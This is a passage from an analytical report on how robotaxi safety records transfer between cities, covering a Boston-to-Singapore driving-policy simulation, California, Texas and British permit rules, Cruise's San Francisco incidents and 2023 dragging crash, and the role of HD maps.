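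Waymo's crash rates cover driving done after the company has mapped a city and corrected for local peculiarities, so they don't show how the software would have done without this work. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in simulation with a much smaller system than Waymo's.

Researchers trained a driving policy, the part of the software that chooses the car's movements, to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short scenes from Boston. They then tested it on streets in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination in 42 per cent of test scenes. It left the road in 36 per cent and collided with another vehicle in about 4 per cent. In most of the remaining failures it ran out of time. A policy trained the same way on Singapore traffic succeeded in 55 per cent, so the move from Boston lowered the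 success rate by about 13 percentage points. Many of the other failures came from the weakness of the training method.

Wang and colleagues next adapted the Boston policy without showing it any human driving in Singapore. They built simulated streets from a lane map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, and gave each car a starting point and a destination. Copies of the policy drove all the cars. A car scored 1 for arriving and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty discouraged it from straying from the human-like habits it had learned in Boston. After a billion simulated steps, the best versions succeeded in 87 to 94 per cent of scenes. Off-road cases fell from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent.

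The same practice on Boston's streets helped much less when the policy moved to Singapore. Adding recorded human driving from Singapore improved the adapted policy only modestly. So in this experiment much of the difference between the cities was in the map, and engineers could correct for it before any car drove there.

This doesn't mean that Waymo's software would fail in 58 per cent of situations in an unfamiliar city. The Boston policy learned from only eight hours of driving, split into nine-second scenes. The simulator also gives the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, so the tests leave out errors in perception. Moving from Boston to Singapore is a bigger change than any Waymo has made between American cities, although moving to London would be a similar one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete maps, local conventions and rare events could still cause an adapted policy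 to fail, and they do not claim it is ready for the road. Waymo paid for Wang's research post.

Retraining the software for each city can reduce the failures that come with direct transfer, but it also makes the old city's crash record weaker evidence, because that record belongs to a slightly different program. An operator that retrains for a new city should therefore test the new version in the old city too, where it has a long record for comparison.

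### Shared software against local risk

The argument for counting a safety record in a new city is that a company's cars run the same software everywhere, so evidence about that software from one city also applies in the others. Waymo makes the related argument that good results on the road build confidence that its approval process will give similar results in new areas.

Crash rates across cities and over time are the right evidence for whether a safety record in one city counts in the next, and so far they support the view that it does. Waymo's rates vary little between its five areas. The rates in the other four predict about 6 injury crashes in Atlanta, and there were 7. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, cites an earlier study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 per cent over 271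 million miles, although most of those miles come from places where Waymo has driven for years.

The ten newer areas are a harder test because several went from first invited riders to full opening much faster. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis only in June 2026, the year after it opened there. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations, and they want every operator to report its miles by month and place. Anyone could then compare the first few million miles in Miami or Nashville with the old rate.

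The opposing argument is that the remaining risk lies where cities differ. Waymo's cars have almost eliminated some of the most common injury crashes, with 96 per cent fewer collisions between vehicles at junctions than human drivers and 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Nearly half of the injury crashes that remain are front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS data the other driver usually ran into the Waymo, so this part of the record depends on how local people drive. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a broader objection from Koopman, who argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

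More miles in ordinary conditions do not answer this argument. As the flood example shows, a fleet can drive millions of such miles without revealing a serious local danger. The evidence has to come from the condition in question, through supervised driving, closed-track tests and separate counts of what happens there.

The two arguments are compatible if the operator decides separately for each safety claim how much to discount miles from another city. Miles from Phoenix should count almost fully in Denver as evidence that a car stops at red lights, provided that the car and its software are the same, but they should not count as evidence that it can stop on packed snow. Any winter miles that Waymo drove in Detroit with a specialist at the wheel would give Denver's residents better evidence about stopping on snow than all 271 million miles.

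## Permit stages in California, Texas and Britain

California's DMV requires a minimum number of test miles before it lets cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and a robotaxi's miles in other states do not count towards it. Texas has no minimum mileage. Britain has passed a law that compares automated vehicles with careful human drivers, but ministers planned to bring most of it into force only in 2027.

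### California's two sets of stages

The California DMV's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and 50 companies held permits under them by February 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018. Companies still have to go through these stages in order.

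California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two stages of testing on public roads, first with a trained driver in the driver's seat and later with that seat empty. Before either stage, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate each ODD as closely as practicable. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not charge them. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the third stage, deployment. Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

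The CPUC has its own stages for passenger service. In decisions of 2018 and 2020 it created separate pilot and deployment authorisations for cars with and without a driver, four in all. Companies carry passengers free of charge in the pilots and may charge fares in deployment. A company can therefore hold a DMV permit to drive its cars empty through a city without being allowed to sell rides there.

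Waymo's permitted area in California has expanded well ahead of its service. On 21 November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area in which Waymo could deploy driverless cars. The new area included much more of the Bay Area and, in Southern California, stretched from Santa Clarita, north of Los Angeles, to San Diego. Waymo began carrying public riders in San Diego more than nine months later, in an area of about 50 square miles.

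Waymo used that gap to test in San Diego before it opened there. But the gap also means that once the DMV has decided on a region, the company makes all later decisions about neighbourhoods within it. Waymo's addition of about 40 square miles in San Diego in October 2026 would have needed no new DMV permit if those streets were already on the approved map.

### The mileage rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It had published a draft a year earlier, held a hearing in San Francisco and revised the text twice. The rules opened California to heavy driverless lorries for the first time and set the mileage that companies must drive at each permit stage.

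| Miles required | Light vehicles | Heavy goods vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With a driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a change to an existing permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Share that may come from outside California | None | Up to 80 per cent |

A lorry company needs a million test miles before it can deploy in California, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reported. At least 200,000 of them must be in the state. Shuttles and other light vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage.

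Lorry companies can count miles driven outside California only if they drove them in the same ODD or a comparable one. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes to the regulations, two ODDs are the same if the road types, lanes, speeds, environment and traffic are identical. They are comparable if they are similar enough in road type, speed, lane use, climate and signs to show that the vehicle can operate safely in California. The company must also submit the reports that California would have required for those miles, including those on crashes, hard braking and system failures.

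This is a sensible way to discount miles from elsewhere, because it depends on whether the conditions match. Oddly, the DMV doesn't offer robotaxi companies anything similar, though they have driven far more. Waymo may use its Phoenix record in its safety case, but even 92 million miles there do not reduce the 50,000 miles it would need in California.

### What 50,000 miles can show

A fleet of fifty cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, could cover 50,000 miles in a week without an injury crash. At Waymo's human benchmark of about one injury crash every 260,000 miles, human drivers would have an 83 per cent chance of doing the same. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15 per cent chance.

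Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is consistent, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, with as many as 60 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 17,000 miles. That is about 16 times the human rate. The upper limit is twice as high for the 25,000 miles that apply to a permit change. The driver aboard a test car, like Tesla's monitors in Austin, may also have prevented crashes.

The threshold for lorries is more informative. After 500,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would be 6 per million miles, about 1.6 times the same human benchmark. But that benchmark comes from city streets, and lorries do much of their driving on motorways, where injury crashes are rarer per mile. A benchmark that matched the roads lorries use would be lower, so the upper limit would be a larger multiple of it.

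These miles also provide little evidence about rare local dangers. In the flood example above, 50,000 miles would include only 250 on flooded streets, and the chance of a crash in those 250 miles would be about one in eighty. The rules require robotaxi companies to test "throughout" the ODD but do not set a share of miles for each condition. For lorries, they also require the miles to cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

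Besides crashes, the DMV requires an applicant for a first deployment permit to report its hard braking and, for driverless cars, its immobilisations over the previous year. If a fleet brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Measuring hard braking is the best use of such a short test, but it helps only if hard braking is a good guide to crashes. The definition of hard braking also leaves out roads with limits below 35 miles per hour, so a hard stop on a residential street would not be counted.

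Fifty thousand miles of testing is a reasonable way to judge whether a system is ready for a small, closely watched service. It can expose frequent faults, but it cannot show that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver, and the DMV does not claim it can.

### The safety case

The safety case is the more demanding part of an application. The company has to describe its argument and evidence on five subjects: faults in the system, the safety of its intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. It must also cover core topics such as the ODD, remote assistance, testing and what happens after a crash. Under testing, the wording makes it optional to explain how the tests deal with unknown unsafe scenarios, although this explanation is the part of the safety case most relevant to an incomplete ODD.

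The DMV asks for a description of the evidence because the evidence itself can be technical and very long. It does not prescribe a standard because, in its view, no single one covers automated driving. A company can follow UL 4600 or another approach as long as it explains which. DMV staff may consult outside experts, who must keep business secrets confidential. Such a review is more independent than UL 4600 requires, since that standard allows the assessor to be a company employee, but the DMV decides whether to seek one.

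To be approved, a system must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not quantify. The DMV, like UL 4600, has thus left the most disputed question open. The public may at least learn more than in other states, because companies must supply redacted versions of their applications, which people may be able to obtain under California's public records law.

### Seven changes that need approval

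Under the California DMV deployment rules, a company must apply to amend its permit before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- adds a geographic area
- removes a restricted condition, such as a type of weather, that the permit identifies
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

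For a robotaxi company, an amendment requires 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD, a fee of $3,275 and an updated safety case with data from road tests or simulation. The company must also notify local authorities in writing, but it does not need their consent. The notice must include the ODD, a list of roads, the start date and the hours. The company cannot deploy the change until the DMV approves it. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, advises companies to allow time for this when they plan operational or technical changes.

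The company may drive the 25,000 miles with or without a driver aboard. As written, the DMV's rules for amendments would let an operator that already has a deployment permit test in a new city with drivers and then apply to deploy there, skipping driverless testing in that city. Waymo usually runs driverless trips for employees, but the rules do not appear to require them.

The list omits two kinds of growth. A company can put ten times as many cars on the same streets without applying, even though a larger fleet makes a mass stoppage worse. It can also start driving in a condition that its permit never mentioned, because there is no restriction to remove. If the ODD does not mention standing water, for example, the company can change how its cars respond to water without an amendment.

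The DMV would have an answer to this if it read ODDs restrictively, treating any condition they do not mention as outside them. Companies must certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD, so a car that drove itself into standing water would breach that certification if its ODD did not mention standing water. But the rules repeat SAE International's definition of an ODD and do not settle how to read an omission. The DMV could fix this with one sentence stating that any condition an application does not mention is outside the ODD.

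An April 2025 draft of the California DMV's rules named snow, fog, black ice, wet road surfaces and construction zones as conditions to consider. The final rules refer more generally to inclement weather, traffic, roadway characteristics and "other known domain constraints". The broader wording avoids implying that the five hazards are a full list, but a company is now less likely to be asked directly about wet roads.

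### Software updates and maps

Software updates are not among the seven changes either. Companies must certify that they will update the software when safety or a change in traffic law requires it, and that they have a process for updating maps when streets change. These duties address drift, but they depend on the company's own checks. The DMV does not have to see evidence about a new software version before the whole fleet receives it.

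The April 2025 draft came closer to requiring that. It would have given companies ten business days to file any material change to their safety case, with a summary. Commenters objected that it was unclear what counted as "material" and that supplying the technical evidence would be a burden. According to the California DMV statement, the agency agreed and dropped the requirement. The DMV now sees the description when a company applies for a permit or when the agency requests it.

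The objection about vagueness was fair, but the DMV could have met it with a better definition. Waymo already formally decides whether each new software version is ready, so California could require a one-page notice after each decision, naming the claims in the safety case that needed new evidence. That would give officials a record of what changed without delaying urgent repairs. At present, officials may learn of a change from a software recall. A company must send the DMV a copy of any safety defect report the same day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may suspend the affected cars until the recall is closed.

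### Emergencies and stranded cars

Some of the new rules help with conditions that an ODD does not list. Emergency officials can now send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company must order its fleet to leave or stay out within two minutes. Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies have had to certify that they can do this and that staff will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

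An avoidance zone works even for hazards nobody anticipated. A firefighter who sees a chemical spill does not need to know whether the ODD mentions spills. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and the two-minute limit covers only the company's order to the cars, not the time they take to leave. The order also has to reach the cars, so a zone would not have helped in a stoppage like the one in Wuhan in March 2026, when the cars had probably lost their connection. California requires a backup communications network and a description of what the cars do when the link fails, so its officials should at least know in advance whether the cars would stop on a bridge.

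The DMV will also collect reports of immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve or drive it. Companies report these monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment. According to the California DMV testing rules, each report includes the time, the coordinates, the number of minutes before a person drove the car, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

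These reports are close to the safety performance indicator for stoppages that Wuhan lacked. Companies must flag when several of their cars block lanes within 50 metres of one another. Cars that stop at the same time a few streets apart would not be flagged, but the DMV could find them from the times and coordinates. The definition seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and sets off again after advice from a remote assistant, even though the form has an entry for cars that an assistant moves by command. The DMV should count these stops too, because they also hold up other drivers.

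No rule requires companies to count how often their cars encounter conditions outside the ODD. The DMV can ask about such an event once it hears of one, but it will not receive a figure like the surprise count in UL 4600, which would show whether new conditions were becoming rarer or more common.

### What the industry objected to

The dispute over disengagement reports matters most for an incomplete ODD. Companies used to report every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The industry opposed extending these reports, arguing that they included many routine interventions and that other measures were more closely linked to safety. The DMV accepted the argument and replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, which it defines as malfunctions that stop the automated driving system from working reliably.

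The DMV had good reason to drop disengagement totals, which were a poor way to compare companies. But the replacement may miss takeovers that reveal a gap in the ODD. For example, a test driver might brake because the car is heading for standing water that the software has misclassified as wet tarmac. Since the sensors and computers are working as designed, the company could conclude that nothing malfunctioned and leave out the event, which the old rule would have required it to report. The DMV could recover this information by asking companies to report takeovers in any condition that the ODD does not mention.

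Lorry companies objected to listing every route they would use, saying the list would be hard to keep up to date as they grew. The DMV dropped that requirement but kept its restriction on small streets, citing homes, schools and crowded town centres. Heavy driverless lorries may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. Aurora, a lorry company that tests in Texas, welcomed the final rules, while Waymo told ABC7 News that it was reviewing them (*Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

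### The power to restrict

The 2026 rules also let the DMV set milder restrictions than the suspension it imposed on Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023. It can cut the size of a fleet, remove an area, road type or kind of weather from the ODD, shorten operating hours, limit speeds or require a person in the car. The DMV first used this power in 2026, to restrict Waymo's freeway driving.

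A restriction on a deployed service normally takes effect after 30 days' notice. The DMV can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. Cars that block roads without hurting anyone might not meet that definition. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. The rules do not require the DMV to publish the data, so residents could be as uncertain as people in Wuhan were when the cars came back.

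### Texas and Britain

Texas law has prevented cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, added a state authorisation for companies that carry passengers or goods with nobody at the wheel, and the Texas DMV began requiring it in 2026. To get it, a company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and supply a plan for emergency services. The law sets no mileage threshold and requires no separate approval for a new city. Tesla could therefore repeat its twelvefold expansion in Austin without asking the state, although the Texas DMV can now restrict or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

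Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives government a much larger role in defining the domain. Ministers decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it may do so. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver's record, which includes crashes by people who are drunk or asleep. Passenger services need a separate permit, and services that resemble taxis need the consent of the local licensing authority, such as Transport for London.

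| | California | Texas | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the ODD | The company, in its permit application | The company | The company proposes, and ministers specify the limits |
| Minimum test miles | 50,000 or 500,000 per stage | None | None in the Act |
| Who approves an expansion | The DMV for the seven changes, and the CPUC for passenger service | Nobody in advance | Ministers, with local consent for taxi-like services |
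| Role of cities | Written notice | None | Consent to taxi-like services |

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would bring small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026, before the full Act was due to take effect in the second half of 2027. Waymo was still preparing its London service in autumn 2026, so the British system had little record, and it was unclear how ministers would handle a request to enlarge a domain. Much will depend on whether they set measurable limits for conditions such as rain. Waymo's summary of its first Californian permit gave no such limits.

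## Cruise in San Francisco, 2021 to 2024

In June 2022 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), became the first company to pass through all of California's permit stages and charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. In October 2023 the DMV suspended its driverless permits, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street.

### From thirty cars at night to the whole city

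Cruise's September 2021 deployment permit covered parts of San Francisco from 10 pm to 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour, in light rain and light fog, according to the California DMV. The CPUC allowed Cruise to charge fares in June 2022. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) describes a service of up to 30 cars that stayed out of the dense downtown core and off lanes with light rail.

The CPUC also ruled that Cruise would need a new passenger safety plan before it changed its operating hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions. The list did not include fleet size, although the City of San Francisco had warned that the draft decision would allow an unlimited number of cars on its streets.

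Cruise asked the DMV for a larger domain in March 2022, ten weeks before the CPUC let it charge fares, and the DMV agreed that December. By then Cruise had driven nearly five million test miles, but only a little over 600,000 of them were driverless, as Cruise (2022) told the CPUC. Even with no serious injuries over that driverless distance, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 5 serious-injury crashes per million miles, more than twenty times the human benchmark that Waymo later used for Atlanta.

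| Date | Decision or step | Area and hours | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | DMV deployment permit | Parts of the city, 10 pm to 6 am, up to 30 mph | No figure announced |
| June 2022 | CPUC allows fares | The same | Up to 30 |
| August to November 2022 | Cruise extends free rides | 70 per cent of the city at night, then nearly all of it; daytime rides for staff | No figure announced |
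| December 2022 | DMV enlarges the domain | Whole city at all hours, up to 35 mph, now with steep hills and roundabouts | 100 planned at first |
| 10 August 2023 | CPUC allows fares throughout | The same | No limit; about 300 at night and 100 by day |
| 18 August 2023 | Cruise halves its fleet at the DMV's request | The same | At most 150 at night and 50 by day |

Cruise called this a measured approach, and it did try each extension with staff and selected riders first. But it was also expanding to other cities, launching driverless services in Phoenix and Austin at the end of 2022 and in Houston in October 2023.

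### Fire hoses and fallen wires

San Francisco Fire Department incident reports describe Cruise's cars getting into trouble in ways that the limits in its permit did not cover.

At 4:06 am on 5 April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a bin lorry that had stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven round it, but a driverless Cruise car pulled up in the opposite lane, alongside the lorry. The engine could not move until the lorry's driver came running back. The danger came from the combination of two ordinary events, a lorry stopping in its lane and a car stopping for a fire engine.

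Two months later, a driverless car stopped in front of water-filled hoses that firefighters had laid across Anza Street, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles per hour. In January 2023, a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between a fire engine and the crew putting out a fire. A car could be within the permit's limits on street, hour, speed and weather and still encounter a hose across the road.

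After a storm on 21 March 2023, in which trees pulled down overhead trolleybus wires, firefighters closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and warning boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, hit a low-hanging wire and carried it uphill on their roofs, through a second line of tape, until the wire's tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power. The officer who wrote the report noted that the car had not recognised that it had hit the wire or was dragging it. Cruise's operational design domain excluded heavy rain but set no condition on storm damage.

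Cruise's December 2022 safety plan claimed that the cars could respond to parades and emergency road closures through their own detection and through restrictions sent to the whole fleet. On Clay Street the detection failed, and a fleet-wide restriction helps only once somebody at the company knows about the closure. The cars failed under the permissive reading of the ODD because they did not cope with the closure, and under the restrictive reading because they did not stay out of it.

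Waymo's cars caused problems too. On the day of the Clay Street incident, two of them drove quickly towards firefighters who were clearing a fallen tree and stopped a few feet away. Most of the fire department's reports date from May 2023 or later, as both companies added cars, according to Mission Local (2023). In June the department renamed its "Unusual Occurrence" form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The City of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on these new hazards.

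### The vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already give free driverless rides there around the clock, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote removed a commercial limit, rather than opening the city to robotaxis as people often say, and gave Cruise a reason to run more cars.

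The city had asked the CPUC to expand the service in smaller steps by keeping it out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, capping each increase in the fleet and publishing performance data before each expansion. It cited 92 unplanned stops that people had reported through emergency calls between late May and December 2022, most of them involving Cruise cars.

In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC found the incidents concerning but described the city's reports as anecdotes that were not enough to change its decision. It also declined to alter the domain or limit the fleet, because the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars could drive safely. But the DMV had approved the domain without public participation, as the City of San Francisco had pointed out in its protest. The city therefore had no formal role at the agency that could change the domain.

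The city also argued that Cruise's injury rate was much higher than that of human drivers, apparently on the basis of four crashes in about 790,000 miles. The CPUC replied that the distance was too short, that three of the four cars had safety drivers aboard and that other road users had rear-ended three of the four. The CPUC was right that the distance was too short. Four crashes over that distance make about 5 per million miles, which is four times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues later calculated for San Francisco and three quarters of Waymo's benchmark. But the CPUC's own statement that Cruise had a good safety record was based on similarly little driving.

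The next evening about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network that its staff used to reach the cars. North Beach was inside the domain at that hour, but the domain did not require a minimum quality of mobile connection. A few days later a Cruise car drove into wet concrete on a street that workers were repaving. The street was on the approved map, but the map did not show whether the concrete had set.

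On 17 August a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. Cruise said that its software had identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view, according to Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco*. The company added that the engine was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light, and that this made its path harder to predict. The car's passenger went to hospital.

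The following day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*). Fewer cars meant fewer encounters with fire crews and smaller mass stoppages. But the remaining cars still drove the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather, and their software had the same weaknesses.

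### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise later commissioned two outside reviews. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reviews in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

At 9:29 pm a Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan.

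| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 |
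| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver, who fled, started the sequence. But the Cruise car had more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. About five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. It also did not brake immediately when she landed in front of the car, which would have prevented the car from hitting her. The car covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet between them in the half-second before the software reacted.

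Exponent doubted that a human driver could have reacted in time to avoid the first impact. But it concluded that an alert driver would have avoided the dragging, because they would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

According to Carrier Management (2024), the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had struck her and where the car was. It classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. In the terms of ISO 21448, the design was inadequate for the situation.

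Cruise's 2022 safety plan included pulling over as a fallback manoeuvre to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". This makes sense after a minor knock from another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its path, and the software did not confirm this before pulling over. The car's body blocked its laser sensors' view close to the ground. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify them as part of a person. The wheel then spun against her body, which triggered a fault response that slowed the car. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Cruise's software had already failed to recognise something caught on a car on Clay Street in March.

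Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. He suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. In Wuhan, by contrast, cars that stopped in place blocked elevated roads. A sound rule would let a car pull over after a minor fault but, after any impact that might involve a person, keep it still until someone has checked.

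Cruise employees described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was rare, and no list of conditions would have included it. But a rule against moving after such an impact would have prevented the dragging without anyone having to predict how the woman came to be there.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Remote contractors in Arizona initially classed the crash as a minor collision. Nobody at Cruise appears to have called the emergency services, but a bystander did. At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's response team received a message that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew this by the time Cruise met regulators that day.

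Cruise played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but connection problems made it hard for some regulators to see, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. City officials saw the whole video and discussed it. The DMV maintained that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the clip shown to journalists ended at the impact.

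The DMV suspended the driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The CPUC's authorisation depended on the DMV's, so Cruise lost that too. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the suspension to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead. This account warrants some caution because Smith (2024) notes that Cruise and GM were both the firm's clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

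Cruise might have kept its permits if it had disclosed more, but its cars would still have had the fault. It kept its fleet running for three weeks after the crash, with software that could have made another car pull over in the same way. The chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The agency had separately opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians. It had received reports of two crashes and found two public accounts of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

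Koopman also blames the pace of expansion. He argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, despite ample warning from the incidents with emergency crews, and that one could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. The fire department's reports support him. Firefighters had recorded a car driving over hoses six months before the DMV opened the whole city to Cruise, and neither California agency required Cruise to fix such problems before expanding.

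### The return with drivers

The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In spring 2024 Cruise returned cars to Phoenix, first with people driving them, then with the software driving and a safety driver aboard. It later began supervised driving in Houston and Dallas. That autumn it planned to return to the Bay Area with a few cars in Sunnyvale and Mountain View, but not in San Francisco.

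In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. On 10 December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars. By then Cruise had not resumed driverless rides in any city.

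## Outdated maps as a changed operating domain

Most street changes are less dramatic than the wet concrete that a Cruise car drove into. When a city repaints a lane line or adds a crossing, a robotaxi that relies partly on a detailed map has the wrong information.

### What the map holds

High-definition maps are accurate to within centimetres and record more than the positions of lanes and signals. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, published maps made by Argo AI, a self-driving company. The maps describe each lane by its left and right boundaries, the colour and type of its markings, and the lanes it connects to. They also record crossings, the height of the ground every 30 centimetres, and the drivable area, which is all the surface a car could use without damage, including shoulders where driving may be illegal.

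Waymo's maps also include traffic signals, stop signs, speed limits and local rules (Waymo, 2020). San Francisco, for example, has "Safety Zones" beside some bus and streetcar stops. Unless signs indicate otherwise, a car may not exceed 10 miles per hour when passing a bus stopped near one, so Waymo stores the zones in its map.

The car uses the map to work out where it is, which helps in tunnels and between tall buildings, where GPS is weak. The map also helps it predict what other vehicles will do. In Waymo's example, the map shows a stop sign on a side street at a junction the car is approaching. If a vehicle on that street is going too fast to stop, the Waymo can react early. Elghazaly (2023) describes such a map as a "virtual sensor", because it contains readings that other vehicles took earlier.

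Those earlier readings can conflict with what the car's sensors detect. The mapping company HERE says in *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions* that object detection always takes priority over the map. That rule is right for a new stop sign, but it doesn't help when a change leaves nothing to detect. If San Francisco lowered the speed limit past Safety Zones without putting up signs, the cars would follow the old limit until someone edited the map.

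### The map as part of the boundary

An operator that drives only where it has mapped needs each street to lie inside the service area and the map to describe that street correctly. The service map in a passenger's app shows only the service area. If a city makes a two-way street one-way overnight, a robotaxi parked there is by morning outside the conditions its operator tested, although it has not moved and nobody has edited the written ODD.

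Whether a map error takes the car outside its domain depends on what the operator claims the car can handle. Waymo says its software can recognise a road closure or construction zone that is missing from the map and adjust in real time. By that claim, these errors are inside the domain, and Waymo needs evidence that its cars cope with them. Other errors, such as a reversed lane, might be outside it. A good ODD would therefore list the map errors a car must tolerate and those that should make it stop or turn away.

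*Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving*, a project page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that the more a map contains, the faster it goes out of date. The project aims to enable a car to check the map against its own sensor data and mark parts of the map as invalid. A car that did this reliably would detect when a changed street had taken it outside its operational design domain.

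### How operators keep maps current

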